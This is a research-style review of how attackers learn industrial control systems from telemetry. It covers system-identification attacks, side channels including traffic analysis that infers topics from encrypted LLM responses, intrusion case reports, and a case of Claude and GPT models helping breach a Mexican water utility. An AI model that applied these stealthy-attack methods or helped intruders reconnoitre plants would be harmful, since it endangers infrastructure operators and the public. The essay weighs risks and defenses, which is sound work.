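An attacker who wants a particular physical effect needs to know how the machine responds. De Sá, Carmo and Machado studied this case in *Covert Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2016). Their attacker listens to the traffic between an electric motor and its controller, uses it to fit a model of each, and later alters the data passing between them.

The attacks came close to their intended effects even when a fifth of the samples were lost during learning. One meant to make the motor overshoot its target by 50% made it overshoot by 45.94%, and one meant to hold it 10% too low held it 9.8% too low. This accuracy also helps the attacker stay hidden, since a crude attack might make the machine behave in ways that people nearby would notice. De Sá, Carmo and Machado left defenses to future work, and said they planned to look for ways to make the information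 these attacks rely on harder to obtain.

The attacker in this study learned passively, but the attack was active. To fit the model this way, the attacker also had to know the order of the system's equations in advance, as de Sá, Prado and colleagues (2024) explain in *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures*, a survey of such work. They suggest that an attacker could infer the order from knowing the type of plant and controller.

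They also warn that passive identification is slow and can fail while the system is in a steady state, as the theory suggests. If the plant changes, the model may soon be out of date and the attacker has to start again.

De Sá and colleagues compare passive identification to breaking a code with whatever pairs of plain and encrypted messages turn up. In active identification, the attacker injects signals and watches the response, which is more like choosing the messages to be encrypted. Active identification is faster, but it requires write access and is easier to detect. In a study they review, Phillips and colleagues (2019) used an active method against systems that hold a constant setpoint, where an attacker can learn little from normal data. Phillips and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and claimed it was stealthy, but De Sá and colleagues think that claim needs checking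 against better detectors.

The evidence in the survey is also narrow. Its table covers nine studies published from 2017 to 2022, and in six of them the attacker learned passively. Four of the nine targeted an electric motor. The survey's lead author, Alan Oliveira de Sá, also wrote or co-wrote eight of the nine studies, so other groups have done little to confirm the results.

The most realistic of the nine may be the one by Pasetti, Ferrari and colleagues (2021), which targeted a real battery storage system attached to a solar power plant. According to de Sá and colleagues, Pasetti's team trained a neural network on the traffic between the battery and its controller until it could imitate the battery's behavior, then used the imitation to hide interference. The battery was nonlinear, and the attacker did not know its control algorithms. The battery's log was probably more informative than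 that of a motor running at constant speed, because a battery beside solar panels charges and discharges all the time.

### Making the learning harder

De Sá and colleagues recommend keeping intruders off the control network, encrypting and authenticating the data in case someone gets in, and making the system hard to learn in case someone can read the data anyway. The first two defenses do little about an agent that has permission to read the data. The agent receives the data decrypted, and so does anyone who takes over its account.

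According to the survey, researchers have done little work on making systems hard to learn. The survey's examples use controllers that switch between settings. Switching may confuse a program that expects one fixed controller, but it may also help a watcher who notices the switches, as retuning the thermostat did in the heated room.

Changing the plant itself looks more promising. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2022) describes a "moving target defense" that keeps changing how the plant, or an extra subsystem attached to it, responds. Because the owner keeps the sequence of changes secret, an attacker has to rely on an imperfect model, and the attacker's mistakes may reveal the attack. Many owners can't vary the physics of their equipment at will, but an added subsystem may get around this.

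Among more recent work, *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) is about defending against such learning, and *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) is about how detectable it is.

### Two studies from October 2026

In *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks*, Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues (2026) agree that passive observation is not enough when a controller holds a plant steady. Their attacker therefore sits between the plant and the controller, where it can read and alter the data going both ways.

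In a simulation of one small motor, the attacker learned the motor's full behavior within 45 readings and then, without setting off the alarm, made it follow a course of the attacker's choosing. The attacker began without a model of the motor or the controller, but knew the alarm's threshold, knew that the system was linear and stable, and already had an estimate of how strongly the motor reacts to interference.

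The simulation had no noise, and Mattos and colleagues expect that noise would make the learning only approximate. They also concede that their alarm was weaker than common statistical tests and that a defender could detect the attack by its regularity. Most of the learning depended on injected signals, so the result is better evidence of the value of write access than of what an attacker with read-only access could learn.

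The attacker in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) is much closer to a passive observer. It learns only from recordings of normal driving, and starts altering a sensor signal after it has finished learning. The researchers assume that the attacker can record unnoticed for a long time and decode the vehicle's messages into physical quantities, and that driving conditions during the attack match those in the recordings.

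In a simulated electric car, the attack caused a lane departure of 2.51 meters while the alarm rate stayed normal. When ud din and colleagues tried it on a truck simulator connected to real vehicle-network hardware, the truck ended up going 7.7 km/h too fast. They also used recordings from a real truck, but only to check that the false readings looked normal; no vehicle responded to them.

Ud Din and colleagues tested five published intrusion detectors on the simulated car. Two that monitored only the falsified signal caught 0.1% of the attack samples. Three that compared several signals caught between 23% and 28%, although two of those had been trained on examples of the same attack. The researchers conclude that the best defense is to check sensors against one another.

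As with the power grid, the attacker mainly had to learn what normal data look like. The car's own steering control then responded to the false position. Passive data are therefore more useful for deceiving a system than the theory of system identification might suggest, because the attacker can rely on the plant's own controller to produce the response.

### What the attackers already understood

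Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) write in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* that people have described attacks on industrial control systems (ICS) as "both easy and impossible". They argue that an attacker who wants a specific physical effect needs process comprehension, an engineering understanding of the plant that goes beyond its data. A column of numbers doesn't show which valve it belongs to, what lies downstream, whether a limit protects the equipment or only product quality, or how an operator would respond to a strange reading.

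Researchers gave every attacker in the data-driven studies some understanding at the start, so the attackers' success with little or no model may not contradict the previous point.

| Study | What the attacker knew beforehand | What it read | What it altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The full grid model | Nothing needed for learning | Enough meters to mislead the check |
| Kim and colleagues | Part of the grid's layout, if it saw only some meters | All the meters, or about 2% of them in the larger grid | Some meters |
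| *Covert Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* | The order of the system's equations | Commands and measurements | Data between controller and motor |
| Mattos and colleagues | The alarm's threshold, and that the system was linear and stable | Commands and measurements | Commands and measurements |
| ud din and colleagues | What the vehicle's messages mean | Recordings of several sensors | One sensor signal |

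The researchers also chose the target, the signals to falsify and the outcome that counted as harm. For example, someone who already understood a car decided that its position in the lane was worth attacking, and a learning program then found false readings that would work. These studies are good evidence that data can replace a numerical model of a small system that somebody already understands, but hardly any evidence that a program could learn from an unfamiliar refinery's telemetry what would damage it.

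A refinery also has many interacting control loops, along with safety devices and human operators that most of these simulations leave out. Many of the simulated systems are linear throughout, but the water-tank rig was not. When a tank ran dry, the attacker's exact model no longer matched the rig, and the alarm went off.

Process comprehension may be less of an obstacle for an attacker who gets hold of a diagnostic agent's data. An eavesdropper on a network has to work out what each signal means, whereas an agent's owner may have already labelled the signals and supplied drawings and past fault reports. These studies used model-fitting programs and neural networks trained for a single task, so the results don't show whether a language-model agent could combine such material.

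In all of these studies, the harm began only when the attacker changed a reading, a command or a piece of equipment. With read access alone, each attacker would have had a model or a recording but no way to use it.

To measure the hazard of reading itself, researchers would have to give two attackers the same write access and let only one of them see the telemetry. Two of the studies come close to this, with different results. In the simulated power grid, hiding about 98% of the sensors made almost no difference, as long as the attacker could still read the right ones. But when ud din and colleagues stopped their attacker from using the other sensors, the car's peak deviation fell from 2.51 meters to 0.83, within the 0.9 meters the lane allowed on either side. The attack still went undetected. An owner who wants to limit what an agent can read would therefore need to know which signals matter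 most to an attacker, and just reducing the number of signals may achieve very little.

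## Side-channel experiments in which ordinary readings revealed hidden activity

An owner who decides what an agent may read has to judge how much each reading reveals, and even experts have misjudged this. Some of the best-documented mistakes involve side channels, which are measurable by-products of a system's operation, such as power use or timing, that reveal hidden information. The attackers in the grid and motor simulations read the signals that ran the system, whereas a side-channel reading may seem unrelated to the secret it reveals.

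### How averaging uncovers a small effect

A side channel exists when a hidden activity changes something measurable. The change may be much smaller than the random variation in the readings, so a single reading reveals little. Over many readings, the random variation tends to cancel out and the change remains.

Suppose a bus driver sometimes stops for coffee, which adds one minute to the journey. Traffic also makes journey times vary at random, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If σ is the standard deviation of one reading, the average of n independent readings has a random error of

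σ / √n

The average of 4 journeys is therefore typically off by 5 minutes, the average of 100 by 1 minute, and the average of 10,000 by 0.1 minutes. To find the coffee stop, a passenger has to compare two averages, and the error of the difference is √2 times as large. With 100 journeys of each kind, that error is 1.4 minutes, which is too large to reveal a one-minute stop. With 10,000 of each kind, it is 0.14 minutes, a seventh of the length of the stop.

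Halving the error takes four times as many readings. The same rule limits how much an owner can hide by adding noise. With ten times as much noise, a watcher needs a hundred times as many readings for the same accuracy, which may be impractical but isn't impossible.

Averaging only removes noise that is unrelated to the hidden activity. If the driver mostly stops for coffee when traffic is light, coffee stops could still appear to speed up the bus, even after averaging a million journeys. The passenger also needs a way to tell journeys with a coffee stop from those without, or at least a guess to test.

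### From payment cards to a processor's energy meter

Transistors use a little energy when they switch, so a chip's power use depends slightly on the data it is processing. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun measured smart cards and other devices with laboratory equipment, and showed in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999) that this dependence was enough to reveal secret keys. In one test, the effect of a single bit of data was several times smaller than the ordinary variation in the readings, but it stood out when they averaged 10,000 readings. They extracted keys from almost 50 products. Several vulnerable products had already passed security reviews, because the reviewers had analyzed the readings too simply.

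An attacker of this kind needed to get hold of the device. David Oswald, who helped develop a later attack called PLATYPUS, said in the University of Birmingham's *PLATYPUS reveals new vulnerabilities discovered in Intel processors* that power side channels had previously mattered only for "small embedded devices like payment cards".

PLATYPUS needed no laboratory equipment because modern processors track their own energy use to help them stay within heat and power limits. For about seven years, Linux let anyone logged in to a computer with an Intel processor read the running total. Reading this telemetry did not alter the system.

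Lipp, Kogler and colleagues showed in *PLATYPUS* (2021) that a program with an ordinary user's permissions could use these readings to recover encryption keys from the core of the operating system and from an enclave, a protected area of memory meant to keep secrets even from the computer's administrator. Recovery took 26 hours when there was little noise from other activity and 277 hours under real-world conditions.

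The operating system randomizes where its core sits in memory to hinder attackers, but the same readings revealed the location within 20 seconds. When other work took up half of the computer's capacity, this attack succeeded only 22% of the time. Taking ten times as many readings raised the success rate to 46%.

Lipp and colleagues also recovered a different kind of key from an enclave within 100 minutes. But the attacker in that experiment had an administrator's powers and controlled how the protected program ran, so the result is weaker evidence of what someone could learn by reading alone.

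Lipp and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Fusi, who tried to recover keys through this energy meter and concluded that it updated too slowly for an attack. An expert asked that year might reasonably have told an owner that the meter was safe to share. In 2018, a study by Mantel and colleagues distinguished some keys from others but did not recover one. Lipp and colleagues later found that one of the meter's values updated twenty times as often as the documentation stated.

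What the readings revealed also depended on how the meter worked. Lipp and colleagues tested nine Intel processors, and the readings from all of them revealed something about which instructions were running. Readings from the oldest did not reveal the data being processed, because that processor estimated its energy use instead of measuring it.

### How Linux and Intel restricted the meter

The researchers told Intel about the problem in November 2019 and kept it confidential for a year. On 10 November 2020, the day it became public, Linux developers restricted access to the meter to root, the administrator account. According to the Linux kernel's *ChangeLog 5.9.8* (2020), they did this rather than switch the meter off because some programs need it, including one that keeps power management working correctly.

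Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* states that ordinary software had no explicit need for the meter, so restricting access followed the principle of least privilege. But unless an administrator sets up a narrower form of access, other companies' monitoring tools must now run as root to keep reading the meter, and root can change almost anything on the computer. Giving an AI agent root access just to read the meter would be worse than letting it read the meter without root.

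Limiting the meter to root also does not protect an enclave from the administrator, who has root access. Intel therefore added random noise to the readings on computers that use enclaves, and let owners of other computers turn the noise on. In Intel's example, a program uses 169 or 171 joules depending on its data, and the meter reports a random figure between 165 and 185 in both cases.

People who use the meter to track energy lose little accuracy if they read it slowly. The noise typically changes the reported power by less than 2% at one-second intervals, but by 5% to 15% at intervals of a tenth of a second. Intel's first version of this protection, in 2020, replaced the measurement with an estimate that could be off by as much as 50%. Intel introduced the noise in 2021. In 2024 it extended the noise to a second place where server processors reported the same energy total, which shows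 that an owner who restricts a reading has to find every copy of it.

Intel considers most attacks through the meter difficult and slow, and rated the problem medium in severity. Lipp and colleagues warn that coarser sources, such as a battery monitor, may still reveal which applications are running.

### What an electricity meter reveals about a household

Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues (2010), in *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter*, recorded the total power use of three homes every second for two months. Software grouped similar patterns in the readings without training on known appliances. For at least three days, the residents kept journals of when they switched lights and appliances on and off. The researchers used these journals to interpret the patterns.

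The total power reading alone indicated when people were at home, when they slept and when they ate. During one breakfast, the software distinguished the stove, the coffee maker, the toaster and two computer screens. When someone broke into a researcher's car, an event nobody was studying, the readings showed exactly when the motion-activated lights in his carport came on.

A stove causes a large and sudden jump in power use, so these inferences depended more on frequent readings than on averaging. Molina-Markham and colleagues acknowledge that meters then in use took readings too rarely to show many of the patterns; those in Ontario, for example, took one every 5 to 60 minutes. The researchers describe their method as highly accurate but give no error rate, and three homes are too few to show how well it would work elsewhere. They suggest that the data could reveal whether parents had left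 a child home alone, but report no test of this.

Sacramento's electricity utility and the police later acted on such inferences. For more than a decade, they searched customers' meter data for signs of illegal cannabis growing. According to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025), the utility sent police over 33,000 tips about homes with high usage. Its own analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or simply a large house could also explain high usage. The digital-rights group EFF, which represents the people who brought the case, says a court ended the program because it violated a California privacy law.

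The utility set its threshold at 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 and lowered it over time. A monthly total reveals very little about what happens inside a house, so the utility seems to have overestimated what it could learn from its readings. The mistake with the energy meter was to underestimate this, and both mistakes can harm people.

### Topics of encrypted conversations

A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many chatbots send each token to the user as it is produced. Encryption hides the text, but each encrypted piece is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore see how large the pieces are and when they arrive. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an AI assistant's responses and infer the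 topic of 53%.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an observer could pick out encrypted conversations on one sensitive topic. The researchers asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 wordings 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses, then tested them on wordings the classifiers had not seen. The score reflects both how many of the target conversations a classifier flags and how many of its flags are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest result was 71.2%.

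McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, a classifier could find a fifth of those conversations without any false alarms for the same 17 models. They advise reading these projections conservatively. If a classifier wrongly flagged just one ordinary conversation in 10,000, it would raise five false alarms for every correct one, and a sample of 11,716 ordinary questions is too small to measure an error rate much lower than that. The study also covers only one topic and single questions, though longer conversations might reveal more.

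McDonald and Bar Or, who both work at Microsoft, began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a response. The researchers compared this with two other defenses on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that they found unusually hard to protect.

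| Defense | Score without it | Score with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text added to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Mostly hides sizes, not timing |
| Five tokens sent at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger chunks |
| Fake pieces mixed in | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

For most of the other models the researchers tested, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), its announcement of the findings, Microsoft says its own fix reduced the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. But Microsoft was judging its own product, and a score of 92.9% still sounds high.

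The judgment is plausible, because small differences in the score matter a great deal when the target topic is rare. For a Microsoft-hosted model with a score of 90.1%, only about one alarm in a hundred was projected to be correct. For another with a score of 93.4%, every alarm was projected to be correct if the classifier was set to find only 5% of the target conversations, but only about one in forty if it was set to find 10%.

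*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) later extended this work to teams of AI agents, using encrypted traffic recorded from ten models and from teams working on ten kinds of task. A classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time and the team's task up to 90.7% of the time. Even the traffic of a single agent revealed the team's task in 66.5% to 78.0% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

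One of the ten categories involved databases with realistic performance problems. Someone watching the network might therefore be able to tell when a company's agents are working on a database, without access to its telemetry. This would be harder in practice than in the experiment, where the researchers hosted the models themselves and the classifier only had to choose from a fixed list of labels after training on examples of each. When they trained it on teams organized in one way and tested it on teams organized in another, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that this kind of analysis requires a capture point on the network and separate training for each agent and provider, and still gives only a probable answer.

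Many of these studies identify hidden activity by choosing from a fixed list of possibilities. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes research that identified users' queries from a set of 50. When the models were set to give more varied answers, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, depending on the technique used to speed up the model, compared with 2% for guessing.

### How far the comparison with telemetry goes

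PLATYPUS is the closest match to an agent with read-only access, because the attacking program used a reading it had permission to see. Intel provided the meter to manage heat and power, a purpose that gave little hint of what else it revealed. A plant owner who classifies signals by their purpose could similarly overlook what else they reveal. For instance, the current drawn by a ventilation fan might show when a confidential production process is running.

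The researchers, though, mostly uncovered a secret or an activity, not a model of how a system behaves. An attacker looking for an encryption key already understands the published algorithm, so only a number is missing, and a possible key can be checked by trying it. Someone who wants to know how a refinery would respond to a disturbance may have to work out the mechanism as well as the numbers, and can't safely check the answer.

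There are partial exceptions. Kocher and colleagues worked out unknown algorithms by using power readings to test guesses about what a device was computing. Lipp and colleagues considered reconstructing a hidden program from its energy use and had promising results for some instructions, but concluded that too many instructions used similar amounts of energy for the method to work in general. In that case, learning an unfamiliar mechanism was much harder than finding a key.

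These experiments also allowed more repetition than a plant does. A computer may use the same key millions of times, and McDonald and Bar Or could ask about money laundering as often as they liked. A plant rarely fails in the same way twice, so a watcher has few readings of any one failure to average. An archive of faults from many identical machines would be more useful than readings from one plant, because it could provide both repetition and labels.

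The most precise experiments also used very frequent readings. The fastest value in PLATYPUS updated 20,000 times a second, while a plant may record a temperature once a second or once a minute. Slow records miss many brief events. But some vibration sensors used to predict when equipment needs maintenance take thousands of readings a second, so an owner can't assume that all telemetry is too coarse to reveal anything unexpected.

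Even without a model of how a system works, someone who knows what is happening inside it can time an action to do more harm. A burglar who can tell from a meter that a house is empty doesn't need to understand its wiring. Similarly, an intruder who could tell from a plant's telemetry when a backup pump was out of service, or when operators were busy with another fault, could interfere when it would do more damage.

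## Case reports of what intruders read in industrial networks

Real intruders have to find data themselves, unlike the attackers in simulations, who read whatever the researchers gave them. Investigators, who usually arrive months later, are the only source of information about what real intruders read. The best-documented intruders were people, not AI agents, and most could do more than read. Their cases still give some idea of which data attackers want, how long they take to read it and whether harm follows.

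### The Ukrainian blackout of 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine for several hours. The security training organization SANS investigated with E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's center for sharing threat information. According to their *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the intruders seem to have entered the companies' networks more than six months before the outage. They used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers, and struck all three companies within half an hour.

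The three companies used different control systems, so the intruders had to learn each one. They also had to find out which devices carried commands to the substations, because they disabled some of them to slow the recovery. SANS and E-ISAC considered the intruders' ability to carry out this long reconnaissance more impressive than any of their tools.

The evidence for the reconnaissance is mostly indirect. Nobody reported seeing any before the intruders targeted the companies, and the investigators inferred it from how well coordinated the attack was. The inference is reasonable, but the coordination can't also serve as independent evidence that reconnaissance made the attack succeed. The analysis is also inconsistent about theft. One passage says there is too little information to tell whether any data left the networks, but a later one says the intruders took what they needed to plan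 the attack.

The intruders needed only fairly simple information. To cut off a town, an intruder has to know which breaker to open and how to work the software, but not how the grid's voltages respond to a disturbance. SANS and E-ISAC do not mention any collection of process values. Some of the useful information was public, since equipment suppliers had posted lists of what they had installed. The investigators warned that later attackers might go further, studying configuration and protection settings and damaging equipment.

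The SANS team gave the evidence that a cyberattack caused the outage its highest credibility rating and rated the technical detail four out of five. The team had malware samples, interviews with operators and some logs, but no recordings of network traffic during the attack and no logs from the substation devices. It had privately doubted the story at first, because industrial companies often blame hackers for ordinary faults.

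### Volt Typhoon and five years of access

In February 2024, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, joined the NSA, the FBI and other US and foreign agencies in warning about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they say works for the Chinese state. The warning, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), reports that the group had kept a foothold in some victims' office networks for at least five years. The group's victims were mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water.

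The clearest evidence of what the group read comes from one victim, where the intruders collected diagrams and documents about OT equipment, including control systems, relays and switchgear, and probably copied them out of the network. At another victim, they looked through folders that included construction drawings. All of this is engineering configuration data.

The advisory also describes intruders reading logs, but the logs came from office computers. In one incident they collected records of successful logins, apparently to study how staff used the network. This may have helped them avoid notice, but they would have learned little from the records about how a pump or a transformer behaves.

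The intruders also may not have been observing the network throughout their five years of access. According to CISA, once they had working accounts, they did very little apart from exploring the network and occasionally stealing new login details. The agencies endorse industry reports that the group's members "do not exfiltrate data". They can't mean this literally, since elsewhere they describe the theft of login details and OT documents. They probably mean that the group rarely copied data in bulk.

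The agencies report no physical disruption by the group. They are highly confident that it was preparing to cause disruption during a crisis or conflict with the United States, because its targets and behavior did not fit ordinary espionage. They base this on their own investigations at the victims' sites, which are better evidence than a vendor's summary. But their conclusion is still an inference about intent, and the intruders had deleted some logs of their activity.

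### Ten months at a small utility in Massachusetts

One of Volt Typhoon's victims, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, has spoken publicly. On a Friday in November 2023, a caller who said he was from the FBI told its general manager, Nick Lawler, that Chinese hackers were in his network. Lawler thought it was a scam until federal agents arrived at his office the following Monday, according to the American Public Power Association. The agents told him that Littleton was one of about 200 victims.

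Dragos, which sells security software and services for OT, helped investigate. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that Dragos told the publication the intruders had been in the network since February. The call came no more than 289 days after the start of February, so the 300 days probably include time after the call. Federal staff had asked to keep watching the intruders, who therefore stayed in the network for about another month.

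The accounts of what the intruders read differ. Dragos told SecurityWeek that they were trying to take OT operating procedures and data on the grid's layout, which could help them know where to attack later. In its case study, Dragos says only that they were there "to collect data on OT systems" and that it found activity close to the utility's OT. Dragos lists no stolen files there, but says that none of the compromised information was sensitive customer data.

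Tim Haugh, a former head of the NSA, described the intruders differently in the CBS News story *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*. He said they were getting access and then trying to lie dormant, and were "not spending more time collecting intelligence". Both accounts could be true if the intruders copied a few useful documents and then waited.

The utility's own records probably can't settle this, because it had started installing sensors on its OT only a month or two before the FBI called. The sensors could not have recorded what the intruders did for most of the year. Accounts also differ on how close the intruders could get to the plant. The American Public Power Association says that anyone with administrator credentials could reach the whole network. According to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade-press article, the utility's separation of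 its networks kept the intruders out of the OT. If so, they may have been unable to read live process values.

The intrusion did not harm the utility or its customers, and CBS News reports that investigators caught the intruders before they had operational control. China denies hacking American infrastructure.

Littleton may not be typical of the 200 victims. It was the only utility that would talk to CBS News about being hacked by China, and utilities that lost more, or that never found out what they lost, may have good reasons to keep quiet. Littleton was also installing Dragos's product when the FBI called, and Dragos's case study is a marketing document that mostly describes the product's benefits.

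### Intruders who study how a plant stops

More recent evidence suggests that some intruders are studying the industrial processes themselves. In its annual report on OT threats, Dragos (2026) describes a group it calls VOLTZITE, which overlaps with Volt Typhoon. The group gained access to American pipeline operations and took configuration files and alarm data from engineers' workstations. Dragos says the group was "specifically investigating what operational conditions would trigger process shutdowns".

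This case comes closest to the hazard of an agent that reads telemetry. The intruders were apparently trying to find out what would trip a compressor, and an AI agent might search the same files to explain why one had tripped. But Dragos does not explain how it determined what the intruders were investigating, and does not report that they went on to cause a shutdown.

Another group, AZURITE, behaved even more like a read-only agent. Dragos says the group took network diagrams, alarm data and process information. Dragos' *AZURITE* also lists controller configurations and data from operators' screens. Cyber Daily quotes the company as saying that it had not seen the group manipulate, stop or modify any OT software, only find and take information that was already there.

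Dragos calls this kind of information "only useful for disrupting operations" in *Launched* (2026), its summary of the report. That seems too strong, because AZURITE's targets include carmakers, drug companies and defense manufacturers, whose controller settings could help a competitor copy a production method. Dragos may well be right about the group's purpose, but the stolen data alone don't prove it.

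A third group, KAMACITE, scanned industrial devices in the United States from March to July 2025. It scanned all the parts of a control loop, from the operator's screen to the equipment that drives and measures the process, rather than one type of device. An intruder could learn from this which devices work together, though not necessarily how the process responds to them.

Dragos says that KAMACITE enables the operations of another group, ELECTRUM, and blames both for the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. In December 2025, ELECTRUM attacked heat and power plants and renewable energy systems in Poland and tried to affect their operation. So the people who learn about a plant need not be the ones who attack it, and a thief who can't change anything there can pass the data to someone who can. However, the disruptive operations in 2025 that Dragos attributes to ELECTRUM took place in Ukraine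 and Poland, not in the country that KAMACITE had scanned thoroughly.

### More drawings than measurements

These cases provide much better evidence for the theft of engineering configuration data than for the collection of process values.

| Case | Configuration data | Process values | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Intruders learned three control systems; accounts of theft conflict | None reported | Power cut for several hours |
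| Volt Typhoon advisory, 2024 | Diagrams and documents about OT equipment, at one victim | None reported | None reported |
| Littleton, 2023 | Operating procedures and grid layout were the aim, according to Dragos | None reported | None |
| VOLTZITE, 2025 | Configuration files | Possibly, in the alarm data | None reported |
| AZURITE, 2025 | Network diagrams and controller configurations | Possibly, in the alarm data and process information | None reported |

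By "alarm data", Dragos could mean a list of the temperatures at which alarms go off, which is configuration data, or a history of when each alarm went off, which is telemetry. "Process information" could similarly mean a flow diagram or a month of flow readings. Even if both terms refer to telemetry, nobody reports that an intruder in these cases recorded measurements over a long period and fitted a model to them, as the simulated attackers did.

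Intruders may take drawings instead of recording telemetry because a drawing is quick to copy and can reveal more than months of temperature readings from steady operation. Documents are also often stored on office networks, which are easier to reach than the plant's industrial network.

But investigators may also miss some of what intruders read. Copying a file can leave a trace on the server that held it, while watching live values may leave very little. Dragos found adequate monitoring of OT networks in only 46% of its assessments, and warns that the data needed to reconstruct an incident disappear quickly. The shortage of cases involving process values is therefore weak evidence that intruders don't collect them.

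After the Ukrainian attack, SANS and E-ISAC advised companies to find out where information about their control systems was stored, keep it in as few places as possible and control who could reach it. But if a diagnostic agent works better with drawings, settings and past fault reports, its owner has a reason to store copies of them in one more place.

### Disruption without much study

Many attackers disrupt industrial companies without learning how their plants work. Dragos counted 119 ransomware groups that hit 3,300 industrial organizations in 2025, more than two-thirds of them manufacturers. They encrypt a victim's computers and demand payment to restore them, which doesn't require knowing what the plant makes. If the computers run the plant's control software, operators can no longer see or control equipment that still works.

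Every OT ransomware case that Dragos responded to that year involved significant disruption. A company whose plant is still running has less reason to call for help, so Dragos likely sees the more disruptive cases. Still, none of the spying groups in the table caused reported disruption in the cases listed for 2023 to 2025, so ransomware was the more immediate problem.

Political activists, and state hackers who pose as them, also attack industrial equipment exposed to the internet. Dragos linked such personas to "lower-sophistication attacks" in its report on 2024, which ASIS International's *Connecting the Dots* quotes. Attackers like these can choose whichever equipment is easiest to reach and may disrupt it by changing something more or less at random, so months of observation would help them little.

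Ransomware is a crude attack that may stop a factory for days but usually leaves the machines intact. Research on process comprehension suggests that an attacker has to know more about the system to damage a particular machine, or to cut power at three companies within half an hour. Limiting what an agent can read might therefore help against rare, carefully planned attacks but do almost nothing about common ones.

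Restricting read access could also make common attacks such as ransomware worse if it left defenders with less data. According to Dragos, organizations with a comprehensive view of their OT detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 across the industry. Dragos sells software that provides this view, and companies that buy it may be better defended in other ways, so the monitoring probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

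Case reports can't show how much an attacker gains by reading, because they have no comparison group of similar attackers who did not study the plant. The Ukrainian intruders prepared for months and succeeded, but Volt Typhoon kept its access for years and caused no reported disruption. With so few cases, either pattern could be a coincidence.

Failed attacks would be especially informative, but they are also the attacks investigators are most likely to miss. If an intruder misunderstood a plant and changed the wrong setting, the operators might blame a faulty valve. Dragos says that 30% of its response cases began with operational problems that the owners couldn't explain, and that 82% of organizations have no clear rule for when such a problem should lead to a cyber investigation. It does not say how many of those problems turned out to be attacks.

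### Intruders who use AI models

Intruders can now use AI models to help interpret stolen data. In January 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. SecurityWeek reported that the break-in was part of a campaign against Mexican government organizations. The security company Gambit discovered the campaign and asked Dragos to assess the danger to the utility's OT.

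Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 items from the intrusions, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. These gave investigators an unusually direct view of how the attacker worked, whereas investigators in most of the other cases had to rely on the victims' logs. Claude helped plan the intrusion and wrote many of the tools, while the GPT models did analysis.

Claude also identified a system next to the utility's OT as a valuable target, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*. The attacker's attempts to log in to it failed, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone reached the OT. The AI models therefore helped the attacker recognize which part of an unfamiliar network mattered, but they had no process values to interpret. The case shows that an AI model can shorten the search for industrial systems, but not how well it would understand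 one. In a laboratory test, however, AI agents found their way through unfamiliar industrial systems and moved equipment within minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*).

In August 2026, the NSA, the FBI and other US agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-written scripts to study industrial controllers in the United States. The hackers disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). The agencies called this an active threat and said it could lead to disruption and equipment damage. The disguise exploits the same trust in monitoring that makes owners comfortable with read-only agents. A few extra queries may be even harder to notice in a plant where an AI agent already queries the controllers all day.

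## Tests of how well AI systems infer causes from telemetry

Researchers have mainly used root cause analysis to test how well AI models interpret telemetry, which the Monterrey case doesn't show. Root cause analysis means working out which part of a system started a failure. An agent that does this well has built part of a system model, because it has to understand how problems spread from one part to another.

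The main benchmarks use online services instead of factories. A large website may run on dozens of small programs called microservices, each with one job, such as tracking shopping carts. These programs call one another, so a fault in one can cause errors in several others. Their telemetry includes metrics (regular measurements such as processor use), logs (timestamped messages) and traces (records of which service called which and how long each call took).

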